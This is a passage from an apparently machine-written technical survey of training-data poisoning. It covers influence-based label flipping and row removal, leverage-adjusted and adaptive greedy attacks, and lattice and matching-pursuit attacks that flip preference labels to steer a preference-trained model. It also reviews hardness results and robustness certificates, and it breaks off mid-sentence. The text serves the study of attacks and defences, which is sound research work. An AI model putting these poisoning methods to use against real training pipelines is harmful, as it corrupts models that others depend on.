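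The procedure never reverses a flip, and it can miss labels that do damage only when flipped together. Suppose a least-squares model with no constant term is trained on the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all labeled +1. Each weight then equals the label of one training point. The test points are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), also with true label +1, and the attacker may flip two training labels.

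| Flipped labels | Test scores | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| first | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| third | 2 and −1 | 5 |
| third, then first (greedy) | 0 and −1 | 5 |
| first and second | −2 and 1 | 9 |

Flipping the first or second label alone does no damage, so the greedy attack starts with the third and never reaches the best pair.

### Scoring points without retraining

Most of the retraining is avoidable. Let a_i be the weight of point i's loss ℓ_i in the training objective, normally 1. If a_i changes slightly, the trained weights w adjust to keep the total gradient at zero, as they do when an inserted point moves:

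```
H (dw/da_i) + ∇ℓ_i = 0,   so   dw/da_i = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i
```

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Removing the point takes a_i from 1 to 0, which changes the score at a target x_t by approximately

```
x_t · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i.
```

This estimate is the point's influence. Since H is the same for every point, the attacker trains once, inverts one matrix and then scores each point with little computation.

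Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the influences of its members, so the k points with the largest estimated effect are the top k when all points are sorted by influence. They call the estimate AMIP, for Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, and other authors call the method ZAMinfluence, after its software package. For least squares, AMIP needs one regression and a sort. A second regression, without the chosen points, gives the true effect of removing them, which is a lower bound on the largest effect that removing any k points could have.

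Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) adapted the idea to label flips in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*. In logistic regression, flipping a label adds y_i x_i to the gradient, so the trained weights move by about −H⁻¹ y_i x_i. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) Their algorithm, IP-RELABEL, uses this to estimate how much each flip would change the target's predicted probability. It sorts the labels by that change and selects them in order until the estimated total is enough to cross the decision threshold. This took 19 to 300 milliseconds per target on a laptop processor. Gupta and colleagues later compared IP-RELABEL with ROBUSTRANGE.

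IP-RELABEL selected far fewer points to relabel than similar algorithms selected to remove. On loan data it selected 67 labels on average, while the better of two removal algorithms selected 440 rows. On hate speech data the counts were 49 and 412. The shape of the logistic loss explains much of the difference. A point that the model already fits well has almost no gradient, so removing it changes little. For a point labeled +1 with a score of 3, removing the point shifts the gradient by only 0.05x, while flipping its label shifts it by x.

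### When the estimate is wrong

Flipping the selected labels often fails to change the target's prediction. The table gives the share of targets for which IP-RELABEL returned a set of labels to flip, and the share whose prediction changed after Yang, Xu and Yu flipped those labels and retrained the model. All the text datasets here use bag-of-words features.

| Dataset | Returned a set | Changed the prediction |
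|---|---|---|
| Loan | 61% | 49% |
| Essays | 77% | 40% |
| Movie reviews | 100% | 72% |
| Tweets | 100% | 75% |
| Hate speech | 99% | 87% |

These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that relabeling fewer than 2 percent of the training points can "always" flip a prediction. In later tests by Gupta and colleagues, IP-RELABEL returned a set for every target on only two of 15 datasets.

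Both kinds of failure occur in a small example. Suppose 1,000 training points all lie at x = 1, with 990 labeled +1 and ten labeled −1. The victim is logistic regression with no intercept and a negligible penalty. To change the prediction for a target at any positive x, the attacker has to make the slope negative, which takes 491 label flips.

| Target | Predicted probability of +1 | Flips according to IP-RELABEL | Flips needed |
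|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.1 | 61% | 48 | 491 |
| x = 1 | 99% | 491 | 491 |
| x = 2 | 99.99% | about 24,000 | 491 |

At x = 0.1 the estimate is far too low. The clean model gives its training points probabilities close to 0 or 1, which makes H small, so the algorithm estimates a large effect for each flip. As the labels become more mixed, H grows and further flips move the slope less, but the algorithm keeps using the original H. At x = 2 the predicted probability is so close to 1 that its curve is almost flat, so the algorithm estimates almost no effect for each flip, runs out of labels and returns no set. At x = 1 the two errors happen to cancel.

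### The missing leverage factor

Least squares has a constant Hessian, so one might expect influence to be exact there. It is exact for label flips, which is why sorting finds the best flips against a single prediction. For removals it is not, as Hu and colleagues emphasize, because removing a row also removes its contribution to the Hessian XᵀX. The true change in the weights is

```
(XᵀX)⁻¹ x_i r_i / (1 − h_ii),   where h_ii = x_i · (XᵀX)⁻¹ x_i
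```

and r_i is the model's prediction for point i minus its label. The numerator is the influence estimate. The number h_ii is the point's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the point pulls the fitted line toward itself. Influence underestimates the effect of removing any point with positive leverage, and it does so most for points with unusual features.

The five-point example shows the consequences. Its slope is 5/19, and the attacker wants to make it negative by removing points.

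| Removed point | Leverage | Change in slope, by influence | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.05 | −0.039 | −0.041 |
| x = 2 | 0.21 | −0.050 | −0.063 |
| x = 3 | 0.47 | −0.033 | −0.063 |
| x = −1 | 0.05 | −0.039 | −0.041 |
| x = −2 | 0.21 | +0.161 | +0.204 |

The attacker needs to remove three points. The three ranked highest by influence are x = 2, x = 1 and x = −1, but removing them leaves a positive slope of 1/13. The point x = 3 ranks last among the four useful points, although removing it lowers the slope as much as removing x = 2. Dividing each influence by 1 − h_ii corrects the ranking. The attacker then removes x = 2, x = 3 and one of the other two, which lowers the slope to −1/5. Hu and colleagues call this corrected ranking leverage-adjusted greedy selection.

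The correction also works for logistic regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, divide each point's influence by 1 − h_i, where h_i = p_i(1 − p_i) x_i·H⁻¹x_i and p_i is the predicted probability for point i. They removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training points from five datasets of images, text and sound, then refitted the model. Plain influence typically underestimated the effect of the removal, while the rescaled version came close to it. The difference between the two is large when there are about as many features as points, or more, as in their dataset of 1,800 dog and fish pictures with 2,048 features. It shrinks when there are many more points than features or a strong penalty on large weights.

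Defenders also use influence to look for poison. Rubinstein and Hopkins added mislabeled test images to the training data and estimated how much removing each one would change the model's output for that image. Plain influence again underestimated the change, so a defender who relies on it could miss such a point.

### Points that hide each other and points that cancel

Even perfect scores for single points do not add up to the effect of a group. If a dataset contains c copies of a point with leverage h each, Hu and colleagues show that removing all of them changes a least-squares prediction by

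```
c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)
```

times as much as removing one. For three copies with leverage 0.3, this is 3 × 0.7 / 0.1 = 21, not 3. While any copy remains, it holds the line in place, so removing a single copy seems harmless. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. Statisticians who look for outliers know the same problem as masking.

For example, a regression through the origin might have 14 points: ten at (1, 0), two at (1, 5) and two at (10, 10), where the second number is the response. The attacker wants the lowest possible slope and may remove two points.

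| Removed points | Slope |
|---|---|
| none | 0.991 |
| one at (10, 10) | 0.982 |
| one at (1, 5) | 0.972 |
| both at (1, 5) | 0.952 |
| one at (1, 5), then one at (10, 10) | 0.946 |
| both at (10, 10) | 0.833 |

The points at (1, 5) have the largest individual effects, so the leverage-adjusted ranking removes both of them. The best choice is to remove the two points at (10, 10), which has almost 19 times the effect of removing only one of them.

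Two removals that each help the attacker can also work less well together than one of them alone. A line with a constant, fitted to the points (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, −20), predicts −3.27 at x = 0, and the attacker wants to raise that prediction. Removing (1, −20) raises it to 0.33, removing (−1, 1) raises it to 0, and no other single removal helps. Removing both gives 0, which is worse for the attacker than removing only (1, −20).

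This happens because (1, −20) tilts the line so steeply that the line passes above (−1, 1), so that point pulls the line down. Once (1, −20) is removed, the line passes below (−1, 1), and the same point pulls it up. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. They prove that either effect can make the leverage-adjusted ranking fail, using datasets in which all but a few points lie exactly on a plane.

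### Recomputing the scores after each choice

Adaptive greedy selection removes the point with the highest score, refits the model, recomputes all the scores and repeats. In the four-point example, it first removes (1, −20). After refitting, removing (−1, 1) would be counterproductive, so it removes (0, 0) instead, and the prediction rises to 0.5. Hu and colleagues prove that this method overcomes cancellation for pairs in their setting if the best pair includes the point with the largest individual effect.

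They also tested it on three tasks with real data: predicting the strength of concrete with linear regression, classifying waveforms with logistic regression, and recognizing handwritten digits with a small neural network. In all three, adaptive selection changed the model's output for test points more on average than a one-time ranking did, at every number of removals they tried. It also produced the larger change for more test points than the ranking did.

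Selecting rows adaptively takes more computation than ranking them once. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives a count of about NP² + P³ steps, plus the sort, for ranking N rows with P features once by influence in least squares. Selecting k rows adaptively with exact scores takes about kNP³. Updating the inverse matrix and the leverages after each removal, instead of recomputing them, reduces this to about kNP after the first fit. For other models, each removal requires one new training run, rather than one for every candidate row.

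Adaptive selection does not overcome amplification. In the 14-point example, the adaptive method first removes a point at (1, 5), because neither point at (10, 10) looks important while the other is present. It ends at 0.946, slightly better than the one-time ranking but far from 0.833. Moitra and Rohatgi constructed synthetic regressions in which their upper bounds on the number of removals were ten times better than the greedy method's.

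Huang and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. They tested whether each method could detect that removing less than 1 percent of the rows would change a coefficient's sign. Only adaptive selection with exact scores passed all their tests, on synthetic and real data. The two findings are compatible because Huang and colleagues focused on very small removals and on arrangements that could plausibly occur in practice.

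A classical theorem guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value for certain problems with diminishing returns, where each choice adds less as more choices are made. Amplification has increasing returns instead. Hu and colleagues show that a more accurate, second-order estimate of a group's effect generally lacks the diminishing-returns property, and they infer that the true effect probably lacks it too. But the second-order estimate accounts for interactions between pairs of points, so an attacker could optimize it through a relaxation and find clusters that scores for individual points miss.

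### Flipping labels toward a chosen model

The interactions disappear if the attacker fixes the model that training should produce. For the preference-trained models that Yang, Xu and Lai attack, the task is then to find the smallest set of fixed vectors v_i, one for each flipped label, whose sum is −g†, where g† is the clean gradient at the target model. Their greedy method for this, the Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A), adapts an algorithm from signal processing:

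1. Start with the residual r = −g†.
2. Among the labels not yet flipped, find the one with the largest |v_i·r| / ‖v_i‖, which measures how closely v_i lines up with r.
3. Flip that label and subtract v_i from r.
4. Stop when r is shorter than the tolerance ε or after K flips.

The absolute value in step 2 is odd, because a vector that points directly away from r gets a high score even though subtracting it makes r longer. The attacker would do better to drop the absolute value, and the method's guarantee would still hold.

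Dividing by ‖v_i‖ also discards useful information about size. In the earlier example with features 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, the attacker needs flipped features that add up to 5. Each point has only one feature, so all the vectors line up equally well with the residual and BMP-A scores them all the same. If it takes them in the order listed, it flips 3, 1 and 1, although 3 and 2 would be enough.

The guarantee depends on the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two of the vectors. Let b and B be the lengths of the shortest and longest vectors, and suppose that some set of K* flips brings the residual within ε of zero. BMP-A finds exactly this set in K* steps if

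```
μ < b / ((2K* − 1)B)   and   ε < (b − (2K* − 1)μB) / 2.
```

With vectors of equal length and K* = 10, μ must be below 1/19, so every pair of vectors must be nearly perpendicular. Preference data rarely meet this condition, because many pairs of answers differ in similar ways.

Coherence also yields a certificate that no attack with K flips can reach the target model. The squared length of a sum of K vectors is the sum of their squared lengths plus the dot products between them. It is therefore at most B²(K + μK(K − 1)), and the attack is impossible if

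```
(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)),   assuming ‖g†‖ > ε.
```

For vectors of length 1, a coherence of 0.1 and an exact attack on a target with ‖g†‖ = 5, this proves that at least 12 flips are needed. The simpler bound described earlier, which uses only the lengths, gives a minimum of only 5. A second certificate rules out K flips if ‖g†‖ − ε exceeds √K times the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the v_i.

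### Turning the flips into a lattice problem

Yang, Xu and Lai also propose the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A), which does not choose labels one at a time. A lattice is the set of all sums of some basis vectors with whole-number coefficients, which can be negative. If the attacker could use each v_i any whole number of times, the task would be to find the lattice point closest to −g†, which well-known algorithms can do approximately. But each label can only be flipped once or not at all, and the closest point may require many flips.

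BAL-A discourages such solutions by lengthening the vectors. It appends n extra entries to each v_i, all 0 except for a constant M in position i, and appends n zeros to −g†. For coefficients z_i, the squared distance to the target becomes

```
‖Σ z_i v_i + g†‖² + M² Σ z_i².
```

When every z_i is 0 or 1, the second term is M² times the number of flips. A coefficient of 2 adds four times as much to the term as a coefficient of 1.

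The algorithm then applies Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) reduction, which replaces the basis with shorter, more nearly perpendicular vectors that generate the same lattice. Next, Babai's nearest-plane method goes through the new basis from last to first and rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole number, taking the earlier roundings into account. Finally, BAL-A writes the result in terms of the original vectors and sets any coefficient below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

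If M is chosen badly, an attack that misses the target can have the smallest total. In the example with features 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, flipping 3 and 2 hits the target and gives a total of 2M², while flipping only 3 misses it and gives 4 + M². If M is 1, the totals are 2 and 5, so the correct attack has the smallest total. If M is 3, they are 18 and 13, so flipping only 3 has the smallest total.

Yang, Xu and Lai prove one result for large M and another for small M. If no vector is longer than B and an exact attack with K* flips exists, the best non-negative coefficients are all 0 or 1 whenever

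```
M ≥ B(√K* + √(K* + 3)) / 3.
```

For small M, let ρ_k be the shortest residual that any k flips can leave. Among lists of 0s and 1s, the minimum is an exact attack with the fewest flips if

```
ρ_k² > M²(K* − k)   for every k below K*.
```

No M ever satisfies both conditions, though they note only that a given problem may have none. Leaving one flip out of the exact attack leaves a residual equal to that flip's vector, whose length is at most B, so the second condition requires M < B. The first requires M ≥ B, even when K* is 1.

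Both theorems also describe the true minimum distance, which Babai's method only approximates. With the LLL setting used in the experiments, the distance it finds can in theory be up to √n × 2^(n/2) times the minimum, or about 240 million times for n = 50 labels. Lattice methods often do much better than their worst case, so the experiments are more informative about BAL-A than the theorems are.

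### Recovering planted flips

In each experiment, Yang, Xu and Lai chose a random set of flips, added up their vectors to define −g†, and checked whether the attack could recover the set. The real data came from Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of answers ranked by people. A small language model converted each answer into 768 features.

| Attack | Data | Labels | Entries per vector | Planted flips |
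|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAL-A | synthetic | 20 | 64 | 5 |
| BAL-A | Stanford | 50 | 768 | 7 |
| BMP-A | synthetic | 200 | 200 | 1 to 60 |
| BMP-A | Stanford | 401 | 768 | 10 |

BAL-A recovered nearly all the planted flips when M was small and missed more of them as M grew. On the synthetic data, this change occurred near M = 0.68, the largest value that satisfies the small-M condition. The large-M condition starts at M = 1.69, where the attack already performed poorly. On the Stanford data, the corresponding values were 1.32 and 6.72.

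The synthetic vectors used to test BMP-A had a coherence of 0.197, which guarantees recovery of up to three flips. BMP-A recovered all sets of that size, and its success declined only gradually for larger sets. On a random subset of the Stanford labels, which had a coherence of 0.807, BMP-A often chose wrong flips, some of which lengthened the residual. On a subset selected for its lower coherence of 0.263, the residual often came close to zero after about ten flips.

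In a direct comparison on 50 Stanford labels, both attacks found all seven planted flips. BMP-A was about 5,000 times faster, taking 0.00014 seconds compared with 0.69 seconds for BAL-A. After retraining, the flips changed the model's answer probabilities by a total of 0.224 relative to the clean model.

Yang, Xu and Lai also retrained on the flips that each attack recovered and measured the distance between the resulting model and one trained on the planted flips. The distance was only about 0.012, but it hardly grew even when M was so large that BAL-A missed many of the flips. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that an attack succeeded.

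Planting the flips guarantees that an exact solution exists, which is rarely true for an attacker who starts from a harmful model.

The tests are also easy because, in every row of the table, each vector has at least as many entries as there are labels. If the vectors are linearly independent, as random ones almost always are, the equation Σ z_i v_i = −g† has only one solution, even if the z_i can be any real numbers. Standard methods for linear equations would then find the planted flips directly, however many there are. The problem becomes combinatorial when there are more labels than features. The Stanford experiments began with 20,000 preference pairs and 768 features, but the attacks had to choose from at most 401 of those pairs, which is fewer than the number of features.

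## How close practical attacks come to the optimum

The tests with planted flips had a known answer, which ordinary data rarely have. Data can still be vulnerable when the best attack is NP-hard to compute, or when a good heuristic has failed to find an attack.

### Hardness does not protect the victim

Unless P = NP, no fast method finds the smallest successful set of changes for every dataset. But an attacker has only one dataset to poison and seldom needs the smallest set. If flipping 40 labels would be enough and the attacker can flip up to 100, a heuristic that flips 90 can still succeed. The attacker can also test a set of changes by retraining a copy of the model, and try another heuristic if the first one fails.

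The datasets in the hardness proofs are also unlike most real ones. The corrected vertex-cover construction needs n + 1 features for a graph with n vertices, so a dataset with 41 features, such as Census Income, could encode a graph with only 40 vertices. A computer can find the smallest cover of such a graph almost instantly, so the construction is no evidence that a dataset of 80,136 points with 41 features is hard to attack.

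Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found a strong barrier to protecting learners the way cryptography protects systems, by making attacks computationally infeasible. Suppose a deterministic learner trains on m independent examples, and some bad outcome, such as an error on a chosen target, already has a constant probability over the random draw of the training set. A polynomial-time attacker can then make that outcome almost certain by replacing about √m examples with other, correctly labeled ones.

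The attacker goes through the training examples in order:

1. Estimate the current probability of the bad outcome by filling in the remaining examples at random many times and training on each result.
2. If some replacement for the next example would raise this probability by at least a threshold of about 1/√m, use it.
3. Otherwise, if the original example would lower the probability, replace it with one that does not.
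4. Otherwise, keep the original.

To raise the probability from μ to ρ, the attacker replaces on average at most

```
(2/μ) √(m ln(2/(1 − ρ)))
```

examples. For μ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, that is about 9,200 out of a million examples, or 0.9 percent. With only 10,000 examples it is about 920, or 9 percent, and if μ is 0.1 it rises to 46 percent. The theorem is therefore most worrying for large datasets and for outcomes that are fairly likely anyway.

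Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, extended the result to much rarer outcomes. If an outcome initially has probability ε, their attack produces it with probability 1 − δ by changing on the order of √(m ln(1/(εδ))) examples, in time polynomial in m/(εδ). They also proved that a search that fixes in advance which modified training sets to try, rather than adapting as it goes, needs exponential time on average.

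These attacks do not contradict the NP-hardness results, because they are not designed to find the fewest changes for a given dataset. They also help an attacker little when the model would classify the target correctly after training on almost any clean dataset.

### What a protective hardness result would need

Computational hardness can protect a finished model from attacks, at least in a task built for the purpose. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) attaches a digital signature to every input, and its classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who alters an input must therefore forge a new signature. Exhaustive search can do this, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

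Garg and colleagues also proved, conversely, that if attackers with unlimited computing power succeed noticeably more often than polynomial-time attackers, and the inputs are easy to sample, then NP contains problems that are hard on *random* instances. More precisely, someone could quickly generate logical formulas that almost always have a solution, but no efficient algorithm could find the solutions with more than negligible probability. P ≠ NP is not known to imply this kind of hardness.

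A similar defense against poisoning would need a realistic distribution of training sets for which a successful attack within the budget usually exists, but efficient attackers usually fail to find one. They would have to fail to find any successful attack, because an attacker who misses the smallest one may still find another. The NP-hardness proofs for label flips and row removal establish neither property. Daniely's theorem on linear classifiers comes closer because it assumes that certain random problems are hard, but its datasets encode parity constraints, and it concerns fitting labels rather than steering a trained model.

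### A failed search is not a certificate

Economists and political scientists have used influence to check whether deleting a few rows would overturn their findings. Some then reported the number of rows the method deleted as the number an attacker would need to delete. Freund and Hopkins reexamined two such studies, one on the incarceration of Black people in the American South after the end of Jim Crow (Eubank and Fresh) and one on whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth (Martinez).

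| | Incarceration | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 504 | 3,895 |
| Features | 48 | 211 |
| Published figure | 19% | 5% |
| Influence, rerun by Freund and Hopkins | 33 rows (6.5%) | 136 rows (3.5%) |
| Adaptive greedy selection | 29 rows (5.8%) | 110 rows (2.8%) |
| Integer-programming solver | 28 rows (5.6%) | 110 rows (2.8%) |

The published figures were upper bounds, and the one for incarceration was more than three times too high. Freund and Hopkins's own version of the influence method came close to the solver's answer, so most of the error did not come from the method itself. An attack can look weak because of how it was coded, and they suspect that the earlier software was numerically unstable.

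Simple methods often match or nearly match the optimum where it is known. In the seven microcredit trials, ranking by influence found the smallest set of rows in five and needed one extra row in the other two. Adaptive greedy selection was optimal in all seven. But these regressions have only one feature and a constant. On 156 small regressions from a Boston housing dataset, ranking by influence needed at least 20 more rows than the solver in about a fifth of the cases. On synthetic data with four features and 1,000 rows, ranking by influence removed 922 rows, while adaptive greedy selection removed 409.

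Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, constructed a regression on which both influence scores and greedy selection fail. Initially, one of its two features is 1 for about 1 percent of the rows and 0 for the rest, and removing any 158 rows leaves the sign of the main coefficient unchanged. They then changed the zeros very slightly, so that removing a small number of rows can overturn the result, but neither method finds those rows. Once the 1 percent is removed, the tiny changes are the only variation left in that feature, and least squares can give them a huge weight. While the 1 percent remains, the changes have almost no effect on the fit, so they barely affect the scores for single rows.

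### Exact answers for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, found a fast exact method for a simplified version of row removal. They first remove the part of the response and of the main feature that the other features explain, then treat what is left, x_i and y_i, as fixed. If β is the slope of y on x, removing a set S of k rows lowers it by

```
Σ w_i / (T − Σ c_i),   summed over the rows i in S,
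where w_i = x_i (y_i − βx_i), c_i = x_i² and T is the sum of c_i over all rows.
```

A row can matter because its w_i is large, or because removing it shrinks the denominator and so amplifies the effect of the others. The algorithm starts by guessing that the largest possible change, η, is 0. It selects the k rows with the highest w_i + ηc_i, sets η to the change that removing them produces, and repeats until the selection stops changing. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the result is optimal.

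The earlier 14-point example, in which the attacker lowers a slope by removing two points, shows how the method avoids the greedy mistake.

| Round | η | Score at (1, 5) | Score at (10, 10) | Selected points | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.01 | 0.94 | both at (1, 5) | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 4.05 | 4.76 | both at (10, 10) | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0.157 | 4.17 | 16.67 | both at (10, 10) | 0.157 |

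Adaptive greedy selection changed the slope by only 0.045. In Konrad and Kuschnig's timing tests, the algorithm needed a median of three rounds and at most six. Selecting 100,000 rows from a million took less than a fifth of a second.

On most of the real datasets tested, greedy selection had close to the largest possible effect, although the rows it removed often differed from the optimal ones. The exception was the Mongolian microcredit trial. There, the best set of rows to remove for lowering the estimated effect changed abruptly at one set size. Greedy selection never restores a row, so it fell short of the optimum from that size on. This did not affect the sign reversal in that trial, where greedy selection's 15 rows are optimal.

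For an attacker, a nearly optimal effect is usually enough. Approximation is a bigger problem for an investigator who wants to know *which* rows drive a result, because a greedy search can come close to the optimal effect while selecting the wrong rows.

The method is exact only if the first step stays fixed. In a regression with controls, removing rows also changes how the controls fit the data, so the best set of rows to remove from the full regression may be different.

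### Certificates for larger regressions

Rubinstein and Hopkins instead bound the effect of removals in the full regression. They audited 14 regressions from three published studies using OHARE, an algorithm that proves a lower bound on the number of rows an attacker must remove to reverse a coefficient's sign. The table compares some of these bounds with adaptive greedy selection. Nightlights is Martinez's study of economic growth, and the cash transfer data come from a Mexican aid program.

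| Regression | Rows | Features | Certificate | Greedy attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers, non-poor, period 8 | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor, period 9 | 3,769 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 1.2 |
| Cash transfers, poor, period 8 | 10,781 | 18 | 119 | 224 | 1.9 |
| Cash transfers, poor, period 10 | 10,368 | 18 | 178 | 555 | 3.1 |
| Nightlights | 3,895 | 209 | 29 | 110 | 3.8 |
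| Oregon health insurance, mental health | 21,601 | 18 | 31 | 118 | 3.8 |

In the first regression, the two bounds are equal, so the attack is optimal. In all 14 regressions, the greedy attack removed at most 3.9 times as many rows as the certificate's lower bound, so it was within a factor of 3.9 of the optimum.

The certificate also settles part of the earlier dispute over Nightlights. Martinez tried to find a damaging 1 percent of the rows and concluded that there probably was none. OHARE proves that no set of 0.7 percent or less of the rows reverses the result, and the greedy attack shows that 2.8 percent is enough.

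OHARE builds on a simpler algorithm, ACRE. After rescaling the data so that XᵀX is the identity matrix, ACRE splits the effect of removing a set of k rows on the chosen coefficient into two parts:

```
effect = Σ R_i Z_i + correction,   summed over the removed rows
|correction| ≤ A·B / (1 − C)
```

Here R_i is the response minus the model's prediction, and Z_i is the component of row x_i in the direction of the coefficient. Each row contributes separately to the sum, as it does with influence, so sorting the contributions finds the sum's largest value exactly. The correction covers everything that influence leaves out, such as masking between similar rows.

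ACRE computes only an upper limit on the largest correction. A is the greatest length that a sum of k vectors R_i x_i can have, and B is the same for the vectors Z_i x_i. C limits how much of XᵀX the attacker can remove, and uses the table of all products of two entries of x_i, treated as one long vector. These greatest lengths are also hard to compute in general, so ACRE uses upper limits for them too.

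The squared length of a sum of k vectors is the sum of the k² dot products among them, including each vector with itself. For every vector in the dataset, ACRE adds up its k largest dot products with any vectors in the dataset, then adds the k largest of these totals. The result is an upper bound because the true sum must use the same k partners for every vector, while ACRE chooses them separately for each vector. Computing the dot products, sorting and adding takes about n²d + n² log n steps for n rows and d features.

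Overestimating the correction does little harm if the correction is small. If the sorted part is 10 and the correction is at most 1, the largest possible effect lies between 9 and 11, even if the true correction is only 0.1. The algorithm finishes quickly even on hard instances because its bounds must always be valid but need not be close. On those instances, the gap between the bounds may be too wide to be useful.

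Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that the gap is small for certain data. They assume that the features come from a distribution without heavy tails and that the response is a linear function of them plus normally distributed noise. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the ratio of ACRE's upper bound on the effect to its lower bound is then about

```
1 + (d + k√d)/n,   for k up to about the smaller of n/√d and n²/d².
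```

Categorical features cause a problem for ACRE. A regression usually represents a country, for example, by a feature that is 1 for that country's rows and 0 for all others. If all of a country's rows are removed, its feature is 0 in every remaining row, so XᵀX has no inverse and the bound on the correction becomes infinite. Over 200 of the Nightlights features are of this kind.

OHARE avoids this by subtracting each category's average from the other features and from the response before running the regression. This gives the same coefficients for those features. Removing a row now has a direct effect and an indirect one, through the change in its category's average. OHARE bounds both effects within each category, then uses dynamic programming to find the most damaging way to divide the k removals among the categories. The Nightlights certificate took 25 seconds. The main practical limit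 is memory, because the algorithm stores several tables with n² entries.

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, tested ACRE on simulated data with 1,000 rows. With one feature and up to 5 percent of the rows removed, ACRE's upper bound on the effect was at most 1.3 times the paper's theoretical lower bound. With 200 features, the upper bound was very loose once removals exceeded about 3 percent of the rows. On data with many features, a wide gap between an attack's effect and the upper bound may therefore be due to the looseness of the bound.

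### Why some regressions break after a few removals

Azar and colleagues also asked why removing so few rows overturns some results. They proved that it should almost never happen with well-behaved data, meaning independent rows, light tails, and features that are not nearly redundant. If an attacker removes k of n such rows, a given coefficient changes by at most a constant times

```
(k/n) ln(en/k)
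```

with high probability. This expression is about 0.008 when the attacker removes 0.1 percent of the rows, 0.06 for 1 percent and 0.33 for 10 percent. The constant depends on the data, but a handful of rows in a large dataset should make little difference.

The cash transfer data violate the assumption of light tails. In the regression where removing five rows is enough, household consumption has a mean of 219 pesos and a standard deviation of 172, but the five removed households average 2,018 pesos. The original estimate was also not statistically significant, so there was little to overturn. In the Nightlights data, the removed rows come from a few countries and years, so they are not independent.

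Changing the loss can reduce the influence of extreme rows. Huber loss is squared for small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, which caps how much any single response can affect the fit. The table shows how many rows adaptive greedy selection removed to reverse the sign under each loss.

| Cash transfer regression | Least squares | Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| Non-poor, period 8 | 5 | 5 |
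| Non-poor, period 9 | 21 | 124 |
| Non-poor, period 10 | 26 | 162 |
| Poor, period 8 | 224 | 570 |
| Poor, period 9 | 314 | 817 |
| Poor, period 10 | 555 | 1,145 |

These numbers are upper bounds, so some of the improvement could be because greedy selection is a weaker attack on Huber regression. Still, a sixfold increase is consistent with extreme responses being responsible.

A small set of data points can also have extreme influence by chance. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) derives the distribution of the maximum influence that a set of points has on a linear regression. For sets of a fixed size, this distribution is heavy-tailed even in very large samples, so an unusually influential small set is not necessarily evidence of tampering. If the set size grows with the sample, the tails are much lighter.

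These results concern an attacker who can only remove rows and must work with the extreme points already in the data, whereas an attacker who inserts points can create new extreme ones.

### Why the same attacks ruin one classifier and barely affect another

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested four insertion attacks on linear SVMs and logistic regression: the KKT, min-max and model-targeted attacks, and one that follows gradients estimated with influence functions. The number of inserted points was 3 percent of the size of the clean training set, and the victim had no defense. On most datasets the four attacks did about equally well, but their strength varied enormously between datasets. The table shows the results of the best attack on an SVM, with errors in percent and increases in percentage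 points.

| Dataset | Clean error | Added error | Separation / spread | Separation / allowed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census data) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dog and fish images) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
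| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A low clean error does not mean that a classifier resists poisoning. Suya and colleagues made the Filtered Enron dataset by deleting the 3 percent of Enron points nearest the decision boundary. The resulting classifier had almost no error before poisoning, but poisoning still increased it.

The attacks may agree because they are all close to optimal or because they share a weakness. Suya and colleagues therefore worked out the optimal attack for a case simple enough to solve. The data have one feature, which is normally distributed in each class with the same standard deviation σ. Its mean is γ₁ in the class labeled −1 and γ₂ in the class labeled +1, with γ₁ < γ₂. The learner minimizes hinge loss, but its weight can only be +1 or −1, so it chooses a threshold and which side to label +1. The attacker may insert points anywhere from −u to u.

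The best attack puts every inserted point at one of the two ends with the wrong label, using −u for points labeled +1 and u for points labeled −1. It can have two results. If the inserted points cause enough loss, the learner reverses its weight and labels each side with the opposite class, so the error rises from Φ((γ₁ − γ₂)/2σ) to Φ((γ₂ − γ₁)/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Otherwise, the attack only shifts the threshold. Applying their theorem to three cases with 3 percent inserted points gives:

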